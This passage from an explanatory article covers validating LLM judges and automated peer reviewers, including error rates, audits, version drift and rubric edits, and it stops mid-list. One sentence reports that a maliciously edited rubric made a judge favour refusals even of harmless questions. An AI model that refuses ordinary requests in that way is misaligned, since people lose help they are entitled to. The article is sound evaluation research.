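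False alarms add up over a series of gates, just as they do over separate criteria. Three independent checks like the one for research reports would let through only 0.8% of flawed reports, but they would reject 39% of sound ones. That rejection rate may be fine for rules that a machine can rewrite quickly, but it would be far too high for human authors.

### Deciding every case, with appeal

At the highest level, the check decides every case, and a person reviews a case only when the author appeals. Appeals correct only the rejection of sound reports, because authors have no reason to object when their flawed reports are published, so the 20 missed flaws a month remain.

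Appeals may also save less work than they seem to. If every rejected author appeals, the staff read all 215 flagged reports, as many as if they had read them before rejecting anyone, but 135 authors with sound reports have first received a wrong rejection. Any saving comes from authors who don't appeal. Suppose 60% of authors with sound reports and 40% of authors with flawed ones appeal. The staff then read 81 + 32 = 113 reports, which saves 102 readings but leaves 54 sound reports rejected, about one for every two readings saved.

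The success rate of appeals is a poor estimate of how often rejections are wrong, because authors choose whether to appeal. In this example, 81 of the 113 appeals succeeded (72%), while 63% of all rejections were wrong. If authors with sound reports were more easily discouraged from appealing than others, the success rate would be too low instead. A random sample of all rejected reports, including those that weren't appealed, gives a better estimate.

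### Raising the requirements with the stakes

Clearing a document unread may be trivial in one setting and dangerous in another, so some frameworks begin with the harm that an error could do. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies of LLM judges in healthcare. Only one judge had reached production, and 13 studies had involved no human experts in validation. The proposed framework, MedJUDGE, sorts uses into three tiers:

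| Tier | Typical use | Experts needed for validation | Error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Research and teaching, with no direct effect on patients | A panel at one site | 30% |
| B | Support for clinical work, where a person must verify the output | Specialists at several sites | 10% |
| C | Output that directly informs patient care | Several institutions, with replication | 5% |

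An institution starts with tier A uses and moves up only after meeting every requirement at its current tier. This is sensible, but moving up may change the task as well as the stakes. A judge's good performance on summaries of research papers is little evidence that it can assess emergency triage, so it would need fresh validation on the new task.

The error ceilings are less convincing. The 30% comes from a benchmark on which even the physicians who agreed best disagreed about 27% of the time. The other two are tighter versions of it, and MedJUDGE presents all three as provisional. The larger problem is that each ceiling, like accuracy, combines missed flaws and false alarms in one number. In a normal month, the research-report check misjudges 15.5% of reports and would qualify only for tier A. A program that never flags anything would misjudge 10%, right at the limit for tier B, and if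 only 4% of reports were flawed, its error rate would fall below the tier C ceiling. MedJUDGE also requires tests on cases with known errors, which should expose such a program. Even so, it would be better to set one ceiling for the share of cleared items that are flawed and another for the share of rejected items that are sound, and to apply whichever matches the check's authority.

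## Why a validation expires and how to keep it current

A validation measures an evaluator's error rates on one kind of work. If the evaluator or the kind of work changes, those rates may no longer hold, and this won't be visible in the verdicts.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dear Algo* that a validation applies to a complete instrument: the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the decoding settings (such as how randomly the model picks its words) and the threshold. In their work on Threads, Meta's social network, an LLM judge rates how well posts fit what a user has asked to see. Human raters agreed with 94.4% of the judge's "relevant" verdicts, but they claim this figure only for its strictest setting and for the kind of public requests they sampled. A looser setting would need its own audit.

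The code that reads the model's replies is part of the evaluator too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. If the code couldn't read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last, but the researchers hadn't stored the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from this default.

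### A new model version

Providers replace their models often, and it is tempting to treat a newer judge as a better one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such replacements by having the old and new versions score the same machine learning proposals with the same prompt. They then compared the top 30% chosen by each version:

| Replacement | Average score | Top 30% that changed | Excess over rerunning the same version |
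|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Much of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral is ordinary variation between runs, but each replacement added to it. With Gemma, the average score barely moved while the selection changed a lot, so the average score is a poor test.

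The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone who read only the comments could easily have missed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and in code reviews the same version's scores still separated good from bad. The failure therefore came from the combination of model, prompt and type of work, and no general test of the model would have ruled it out.

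A validation may expire even if the evaluator's version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment run in May and June 2026 with GPT-4o as the evaluator, under the same dated version name both times. An effect that was strong in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper concludes that the provider had silently updated the model. That is plausible, but eight exact zeros could also come from a software fault, and this is only one case.

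### An edited rubric

Criteria drift gives people reasons to keep editing a rubric after they have validated it. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper at ICLR 2026, found that such edits can preserve a judge's benchmark performance while reducing its accuracy in the target domain by up to 27.9 percentage points. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, a longer version of the study, describes the worst case, in which the judge had to pick the less harmful of two answers. After the edit, its agreement with human labels rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target data, where guessing would get 50%.

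The researchers selected edits that caused a large drop, so ordinary editing should usually cause a smaller one. When they tuned the rubric on the benchmark alone, the same judge's accuracy on target data changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. But the 4.7-point drop came with a small rise on the benchmark.

These changes didn't show up in aggregate metrics because a benchmark score is an average over a particular set of cases. An edit can change how the judge weighs two criteria without moving the average if those criteria conflict in few benchmark cases, or if new errors and successes cancel out. One edited rubric favoured refusals and very short replies, even to harmless questions. On a benchmark where refusing is usually right, that preference lowers the score only slightly. Adding a second benchmark doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. In the worst case, the full 27.9-point drop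 remained after the edited rubric had passed two benchmarks.

Suppose only five of the organisation's 200 test reports are about education, and a new sentence in the criteria makes the check misjudge all five. Accuracy falls by at most 2.5 points, which is less than its standard error of 2.7. The staff would be much more likely to notice the errors if they listed the verdicts that had changed and read those reports.

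### Changes in the work

A check can also become unreliable even if no part of it changes. The testing organisation ETS found that its essay-scoring program, e-rater, gave AI-written essays higher scores than human raters did. Polished language used to be a fairly reliable sign of good writing, but AI can produce it without strong reasoning.

A change in the base rate can make it wrong to let a check make decisions, even if both of its error rates stay the same. If the share of flawed reports doubles to 20%, the check passes 720 reports a month, and 40 of them are flawed. Using the earlier figures of 30 hours lost to each missed flaw and one hour to read each report, clearing the 720 unread would lose 1,200 hours, while reading them would take 720. The check should therefore no longer be allowed to clear reports unread.

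Authors may also adapt to the evaluator. Once its verdicts affect decisions, they have a reason to satisfy the evaluator instead of meeting the standard it checks, and error rates measured beforehand may no longer apply. Ananya (2026) reports that this is a practical concern for research in the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) require that automated review not let authors easily raise their scores without improving the science.

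When authors adapt to a check, flawed reports can seem to become less common even if they haven't. Suppose authors adapt until the check catches only 50 of the 100 flawed reports. It then flags 185 reports a month instead of 215. Staff who apply the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates will get (0.185 − 0.15) / 0.65, or 5.4%, and conclude that the share of flawed reports has nearly halved. The share hasn't changed, and 50 flawed reports a month are getting through instead of 20.

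### Verification bias

The staff cannot reliably notice such changes from the flagged reports alone. By reading all 215, they learn the precision of the flags but nothing about the 20 missed flaws. They know only about the flawed reports that the check flagged, so its detection rate appears to be 80 out of 80.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. If those are the patients who tested positive on the test under study, that test's detection rate and false-alarm rate both look too high. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

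Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the rate of five in 40 holds for all 400 patients with normal scans, about 50 of them have the disease. Scaling up the abnormal-scan group in the same way gives about 67 cases, so the scan detects only about 67 of 117, or 57%.

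The remedy is for the organisation to read a random sample of the reports that the check passed. Lawyers do much the same when software sorts documents for a court case. The law firm Hunton describes an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents presumed irrelevant and work out what share is relevant.

### How many passed reports to read

If the staff read 100 of the 785 passed reports, they should find two or three flaws. They can then estimate the detection rate:

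detection rate = flaws caught / (flaws caught + 785 × share of audited reports that are flawed)

The estimate depends heavily on a handful of reports. The last column shows how likely each result is when the check has really missed 20 flaws:

| Flaws found in 100 | Estimated misses in 785 | Estimated detection rate (95% interval) | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% (73% to 100%) | 6% |
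| 1 | 8 | 91% (65% to 98%) | 19% |
| 2 | 16 | 84% (59% to 95%) | 27% |
| 3 | 24 | 77% (55% to 91%) | 24% |
| 4 | 31 | 72% (51% to 87%) | 15% |

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of cervical cancer screening reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

A larger audit narrows the interval slowly. With 400 passed reports and ten flaws, the interval is 69% to 88%, and with 1,200 reports and 30 flaws it is 74% to 85%. At 100 reports a month, collecting 1,200 takes a year, and the result is meaningful only if the check and the reports stay much the same throughout. According to the law firm Sidley, elusion samples in legal audits typically contain 1,000 to 2,400 documents, more than the organisation's check passes in a month. Even samples of that size can give imprecise results. In an example from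 ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, and the detection rate could be between 83% and 99%.

A monthly audit of 100 is still useful for detecting large changes. Suppose the staff investigate whenever they find six or more flaws. If the check is working as before, they will investigate in about 3% of months. If its detection rate has dropped to 40%, the audit has a 76% chance of triggering an investigation in the first month. If the rate has dropped only to 60%, the chance in any one month is 38%.

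The staff also have to keep reading at least a sample of the flagged reports. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unreviewed documents can make the detection rate look too high. If the organisation returned all 215 flagged reports unread and counted each as a caught flaw, the detection rate would seem to be 215 / (215 + 20), or 91%.

Some organisations already audit their automated evaluators routinely. In Massachusetts, people re-read 10% of the computer-scored essays in grades 3 to 8, according to the state education department's page *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. An audit of this size can reveal a fault but won't correct most of the incorrect scores. Government Technology mentions 1,400 incorrect scores in the state blamed on AI grading errors, and a random 10% sample would include only about 140 of them.

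### A maintenance routine

Audits show how the check performs on current work, but they are slow to reveal a change in the check itself. The staff can detect one sooner by rerunning a fixed set of labelled reports whenever they change anything in the check. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends using 50 to 200 cases and recording every prompt version and model identifier. In that study, adding generic rules to a prompt cut a small model's score on a test of answers with citations from 26 to 9 out of 30.

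Because both versions judge the same reports, the staff can compare them report by report. Suppose a new version corrects five of the old one's errors on the 200 reports but makes 17 new ones, so accuracy falls from 82.5% to 76.5%. On two separate sets of 200 reports, a difference of six points could easily arise by chance. But here 22 verdicts changed, and if the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would occur 1.7% of the time.

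Zhang and Yang propose a test for new versions that takes about 200 calls to the model. It looks for three problems, starting with the worst:

| Problem | Sign on the test items | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores no longer separate items | Over half get the same score, or good and flawed items score almost alike | Don't use the new version |
| Items have changed order | The versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Rescore everything or keep the old version |
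| Scores have shifted together | Over 10% of items cross the threshold | Adjust the scores |

They set these limits after seeing much of their data, so the exact numbers are provisional. The first sign also needs a score, because a check that only flags or passes reports will normally give most of them the same verdict. They later applied the rule to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and the result was an adjustment. On a larger set of proposals, the adjustment reduced the share that crossed the threshold, and so changed verdict, from 33% to 19%. Because 19% is still a lot, a new version needs a fresh validation before it decides anything, even after the mildest diagnosis.

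The fixed set also helps when nobody has announced a change. If the flagged share rises from 21.5% to 28%, either more reports are flawed or the check has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. If its verdicts on them shift systematically, the judge has changed. Old reports can reveal a change in experts' standards in the same way.

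Checking for a shift every day makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. When Li repeated a standard test after every new result, it raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each re-scored anchor, betting that the judge has become stricter. It raises an alarm if the money reaches 40 units. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40. A second series bets that the judge has become more lenient, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. This method detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs.

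Anchors can't reveal new kinds of work or authors who adapt, so the random audits have to catch those.

Overrides are a third source of evidence. If editors make the final decision on flagged reports, they should overrule the check on about 63% of them, and in most months the share should fall between 56% and 69%. A rise suggests that the check has become worse or that fewer reports are flawed. A fall is harder to interpret, because editors may have started to accept flags without reading carefully. To check for this, someone else can re-read a few flagged reports without seeing the check's verdict or the editor's.

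### Withdrawing authority

The organisation should write down in advance what will make it withdraw the check's authority. By the time something goes wrong, people will depend on the hours it saves and have a motive to explain away a bad result. If the check clears unflagged reports, the conditions might be:

- Any change to the model, prompt, criteria or threshold returns the check to silent running until it passes a new validation.
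- An alarm from the anchors stops automatic clearing until the staff find the cause.
- Six or more flaws in a monthly audit lead the staff to read another 100 passed reports at once. If the combined results show that clearing costs more than reading, clearing stops.
- An override share outside the expected range for two months in a row leads to a blind re-reading of flagged reports.

When the third condition is met, the first step is more reading, because a 3% monthly risk of a false alarm becomes about a 31% chance of at least one over a year. Stopping immediately would be safer where a missed flaw could do serious harm.

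Someone must also be available to take over the work. If reading a report takes an hour, withdrawing the check's authority to clear reports adds 785 hours a month, roughly the work of five full-time people. An organisation without those readers will have to let reports wait, and it should decide that beforehand too. Otherwise, it will probably restore the check's authority when the backlog grows.

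## Automated peer review as a test of the procedure

In peer review, experts read a scientific paper and judge whether it is good enough to publish. Automated peer review is a useful test of the four stages because researchers have measured automated reviewers in several ways, and one conference has used such a reviewer on nearly 23,000 papers. But the studies don't all measure the same ability. An automated reviewer may be good at finding planted errors but bad at predicting which papers a conference will accept, or the reverse.

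### The AAAI-26 pilot

The system AAAI used for its 2026 meeting ran on GPT-5. It examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could check calculations by running code and find related work by searching the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, about 2,000 of them on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. Of the people asked about the AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors (by 0.22 points) and overemphasized minor issues more (by 0.38).

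Only 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Nearly half (49.4%) thought the AI review had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught. A similar share (46.6%) thought it had raised a concern that a human would have struggled to find.

These are the opinions of people who chose to respond and who knew which reviews came from AI. Every paper in full review got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show how many decisions the AI reviews changed.

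A randomised trial avoids that problem. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) ran one at the ICLR 2025 conference, described in *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review*. Their system suggested improvements to human reviews, such as making a vague comment more specific, rather than reviewing papers itself. They randomly chose more than 20,000 reviews to be eligible for this feedback, and 27% of the reviewers who received it revised their reviews. Researchers who compared the versions blind found the revised reviews more informative. This is good evidence that the advice improved reviews, but an informative review can still recommend the wrong decision.

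### Why finding planted errors is not enough

To measure detection, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous AAAI conference, one error per copy. The full system identified 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. Two people also inspected 35 of the errors. The last column shows how many both of them considered real scientific errors that a reviewer should mention:

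| Type of planted error | Single prompt | Full system | Valid errors in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |

The system did worst on the two types of error with the least reliable labels. A good reviewer will leave out a planted error that is too trivial to mention, and the benchmark will count the omission as a miss. The 63.9% may therefore understate how well the system finds errors that matter, although 35 errors are too few to be sure.

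More seriously, the benchmark, like FLAWS, measures the detection rate (recall) but not false alarms, because all 5,481 of its reviews were of damaged papers. A high score therefore doesn't show that a reviewer can tell flawed papers from sound ones. The benchmark does require a review to identify the specific error, which rules out vague complaints but not long lists of specific ones. Survey respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long and too concerned with minor issues.

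The system could have reviewed each of the 120 undamaged papers once. Those reviews would have served as controls for all 783 damaged copies by showing how often the system objects to a passage before anyone has damaged it. At the pilot's price of under $1 per paper, they would have cost less than $120, plus someone's time to judge the objections.

### Detection and false alarms on the same papers

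Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) include this control in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. Twelve automated reviewers, all but one of which covered both fields, read the papers with and without the errors.

The choice of model made a large difference. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A very long, detailed prompt raised the figures to 61.3%, 53.3% and 37.3%. A result for one automated reviewer therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence about automated reviewers in general. Training on about 79,000 human reviews presumably taught OpenReviewer-8B, a small model, what a review looks like, but the model found under 3% of the errors in either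 field.

The undamaged copies are hard to score because a published or posted paper may contain real errors, so an objection to it isn't necessarily a false alarm. Zubeldia and colleagues had language models and automatic checks classify each clear objection as a real problem, a false positive or ambiguous. The false-positive rate was below 10% for most systems, and objections to the mathematics were the main source.

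That is encouraging for using the systems to give advice, but the classification applies to individual objections, so it doesn't show what share of sound papers a system would reject. If a review makes ten objections and each has a 10% chance of being false, there is a 65% chance that at least one is, assuming independent errors. Also, the tool that judged the mathematical objections was part of Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer and one of the twelve systems compared, so an independent tool would have been better.

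Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, looked at recommendations instead of individual objections. Four language models reviewed 200 articles that leading journals had published in 2026, and 75.6% of their reviews recommended major revision or rejection. The share ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. When the same papers each contained one planted flaw, the models detected 17.0% to 60.5% of the flaws.

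The models all read the same papers, so flaws in the papers can't explain why one model objected to less than a fifth of them and another objected to all of them. Some objections may be justified, since published papers can be unsound and a reviewer can reasonably ask for more work on a sound one. But because the second model objected to every paper, its recommendations can't help separate good papers from bad, even if its reviews sometimes include a real flaw.

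Human reviewers also miss errors, so they are an imperfect standard. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a 2026 study of reviewing at the ICML conference, cites an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. An automated reviewer that finds half of the planted errors may be much better than human reviewers, at least on errors of that kind.

### Judging single criticisms

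Most earlier studies compared an automated reviewer's overall score or recommendation with a human one, which can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers recommend rejecting a paper. One correctly points out that the sample is too small, and the other complains that a control experiment is missing when it is in the supplement. Their verdicts agree, but only the first reviewer has given the author useful advice. A reviewer can also make five correct criticisms and still be wrong to recommend rejection, because none of them is serious enough to justify it.

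Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore split reviews into single criticisms. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Each scientist worked on papers from their own subfield and answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is it correct?
2. If so, does it concern something significant?
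3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

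These percentages resemble the precision of flags. They measure the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are good, but not the share of a paper's faults that the reviewer found. The difference matters because the AI reviewers were told to make at most five criticisms per paper. They averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. If the top-rated humans made as many criticisms as the average human, they made about 4.2 good ones per paper, and GPT-5.2 made about 2.5.

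The same trade-off appears in figures from CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), where several of the researchers work. They turned the scientists' standards into an automatic benchmark and used it to compare their own AI reviewer with two public ones:

| AI reviewer | Criticisms per paper | Share that are good | Good criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 |
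| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 |

A busy editor would probably prefer the short list with hardly any mistakes, while an author who has time to check every point before submitting might well prefer the long one.

Kim and colleagues also found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers would therefore contribute fewer different points than their number suggests, and agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among three people. But adding one AI reviewer to a human panel is worthwhile, because about a quarter of the AI criticisms concerned issues that no human had raised.

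The researchers used the scientists' written comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. Three of them accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: the AI reviewers didn't know the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material in long papers and supplements, or treated minor issues as serious. These findings are more useful to a developer than the 60.0% figure because they suggest fixes. For example, a system could search the supplement again before it says something is missing.

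### Predicting acceptance

An automated reviewer that will decide which papers to accept must give reliable verdicts as well as good criticisms. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) present an AI system that does machine learning research and writes papers about it. To assess the papers, they built an Automated Reviewer, which writes five reviews of each paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. They tested it by comparing its decisions on human-written papers with ICLR's, and concluded that it performed about as well as human reviewers.

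That conclusion rests mainly on balanced accuracy and F1. The separate error rates give a different picture. In the next table, "flawed" means that the conference (or, for the human row, the other committee) rejected the paper:

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 55% | 17% | 0.38 | 65% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 48% | 17% | 0.31 | 63% |
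| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 83% | 52% | 0.31 | 73% |

On the 2025 papers, which the model could not have seen in training, the Automated Reviewer has the same *J* as the human committee but is more lenient. The committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, whereas the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. A conference that replaced its committee with the Automated Reviewer would therefore accept many more papers.

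The 2025 main conference accepted 32% of its submissions. At that year's error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 620 of 1,000 submissions, nearly twice as many as the conference. These would include about 266 of the 320 papers that the conference accepted. The other 354, or 57% of the Automated Reviewer's acceptances, would be papers that the conference rejected.

A stricter threshold would reduce the number of acceptances, but it would not improve how the reviewer ranks papers. The area under its ROC curve was 0.69 on the older papers and 0.65 on those from 2025, so it would often rank a rejected paper above an accepted one. The right threshold also depends on the venue. Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI-written papers to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, where a threshold that suits the main conference would be much too strict.

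They used the Automated Reviewer to track the quality of AI-written papers, and found that newer models produced better ones. The trend is reliable only if the Automated Reviewer's error rates stay the same as the papers change, which the tests on human-written papers can't show. Human reviewers read the three workshop papers, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold, but three papers are too few to validate the trend.

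*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle et al., 2025) reports better figures. Its system combines reviews from several AI "personas", such as a theorist and an empiricist. The system agreed with ICLR's decision on 81.8% of 1,963 papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The comparison is unfair to the system because ICLR based its decisions partly on those same human reviews.

The choice of papers probably made the task easier for everyone. The sample contains every paper that ICLR chose for a talk or a spotlight but only 300 of its 3,115 ordinary acceptances, so the conference considered about two thirds of the sample's accepted papers outstanding, compared with 16% of all its accepted papers. It is presumably easier to tell an outstanding paper from a rejected one than to judge a borderline paper, and most of the difficult decisions at a conference concern borderline papers. The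 81.8% was also the best result from several ways of combining the reviews, and the others ranged from 61.2% to 75.1%.

The AI reviewers became less accurate after reading author replies written by another AI agent. Their F1 scores fell by about 5 to 10 points, mainly because they accepted more of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the models defer too readily to authors. This is a good reason not to let an automated reviewer handle appeals against its own decisions.

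All of these figures measure agreement with one conference's decisions, which another committee might not have made. They also mix several questions, because a conference may reject a sound paper for being unoriginal. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) separates these questions. The researchers had GPT-4o review papers presented at two finance conferences in 2024, then compared its verdicts with publication in the three leading finance journals over the next two years. Papers that the model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published. If the usual chance were 10%, it would rise to 14.4%, which could help an editor decide what to read first but would not justify accepting a paper.

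All of that information came from the model's judgements of correctness and exposition. Its judgements of originality and significance did not help predict publication. GPT-4o is a very old model, but Lu and colleagues found the same split between correctness and contribution with GPT-5. This split also matches the AAAI survey, in which the most common criticism of the AI reviews was that they judged novelty and significance badly.

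Predicting acceptance is also poor evidence that a reviewer can find errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested the reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2, a version of the system that Yamada and colleagues describe, on 115 papers, each with one planted mismatch between findings, results and conclusions. Running on a different language model, the reviewer mentioned 21% of the errors, and the best system in the test mentioned 27%. A model can apparently infer a lot about a paper's chance of acceptance from its topic, polish and ambition without checking whether the conclusions follow.

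### AI reviews against well-paid human ones

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve drafts before submitting them to a journal. The 134 human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

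Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the instructions that the human reviewers had received and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains that GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. This removes any advantage from position alone.

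King and Worthington found that the AI review ranked above the human one in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review and the judge. Because an AI judge may favour AI writing, they also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews still ranked higher. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs without knowing that AI had written one review in each, and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The margin is large, but ten pairs are weak evidence about particular fields or types of paper.

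The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, whose AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but King and Worthington used a newer model and the two studies drew papers from different fields. How errors were found may also matter. Kim and colleagues had specialists in the subfield look for them, and a specialist can recognise when a plausible criticism ignores the field's normal practice. Someone who only compares the criticism with the manuscript may miss this.

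Erz (2026) collects objections to the study in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. An LLM generated the aspects on which the reviews were compared, and nobody checked them against a list written by people. Almost all the papers were quantitative, and the former editors may not have been specialists in the papers' topics. These objections make the exact margin doubtful, but they don't easily explain why the editors, working without an AI judge, mostly preferred the AI reviews.

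A more important limit is that the study compares reviews with each other, so one review of a paper still wins even if both miss a fatal flaw. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal.

Their policy proposals still leave the decision to an editor. In one version, which Turner (2026) describes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, a journal would publish an official review prompt. Authors would use it to revise their paper, then submit the final AI review and a letter explaining where they disagree with it. The editor would read these together with a second AI review, written from the journal's secret prompt, and consult human reviewers on hard cases.

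The secret prompt matters because authors can adapt to the public one. AAAI kept its prompts secret partly for this reason. Even a secret prompt gives limited protection if it runs on the same model as the public one, since the two reviews will probably miss many of the same problems.

Turner dislikes the word "dominate" but accepts most of the result. Earlier in 2026, he and two colleagues proposed using AI for quality control while people judged novelty and feasibility. He now thinks this may have been too conservative for the part of reviewing that helps authors improve their papers. But he wants an accountable person to decide whether a paper is important enough for a journal, because that is a judgement about what a field should read.

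### Useful advice, unproven decisions

The studies cover different parts of the procedure, and each leaves out something that a conference would need to know before letting a program decide:

| Study | What it tested | What it left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Detection of planted errors, and advice in live use | False alarms, and the effect on decisions |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Effect of AI feedback on human reviews | Whether decisions became more correct |
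| Zubeldia and colleagues | Detection of planted errors, and false objections | Accept or reject verdicts |
| Hamroun | Detection of planted flaws, and verdicts on published papers | Whether the published papers were sound |
| Kim and colleagues | Quality of single criticisms | Share of a paper's flaws that reviewers found |
| Yamada and colleagues | Agreement with conference decisions | Whether the rejected papers were flawed |
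| Sahu and colleagues | Agreement with conference decisions | The same, and accuracy on the normal mix of papers |
| Lu and colleagues | Prediction of later publication | Whether the unpublished papers were flawed |
| King and Worthington | Preference for AI or human reviews | Effect on the papers, and publication decisions |

Together, these studies make a strong case for using good automated reviewers as advisers. Experts rate the best ones' criticisms at least as highly as those of good human reviewers, and the automated reviewers make some criticisms that no human made. A wrong criticism usually just takes up some of an author's or editor's time. Stronger models have since replaced most of the ones studied, so current systems may well give better advice, but each still needs its own test.

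The case for letting programs accept or reject papers is much weaker. None of the studies used a direct judgement of soundness to measure what share of the papers a program would accept are flawed, or what share of those it would reject are sound. The closest substitute is agreement with past decisions, and the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected.

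A large conference could measure both shares by silently running the automated reviewer on every submission. Specialists would then examine a random sample of the papers it would have accepted and another of those it would have rejected. They should judge correctness separately from importance, because the evidence suggests that the program may be fit to assess correctness but not importance. If they found no serious flaw in 299 randomly chosen acceptances, the conference could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the program's acceptances had one. An organisation that recruits 28,000 people to review papers could manage a few hundred extra readings.

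## Should unvalidated checks only advise people?

A natural rule is that an automated check should only advise people until someone has calibrated it. ("Calibrated" is used loosely here. It means that people know the check's error rates and find them acceptable.) The rule rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody knows the error rates of a check that nobody has measured.
2. A wrong decision does more harm than wrong advice, because a person stands between advice and outcome.
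3. That person can tell good flags from bad ones.
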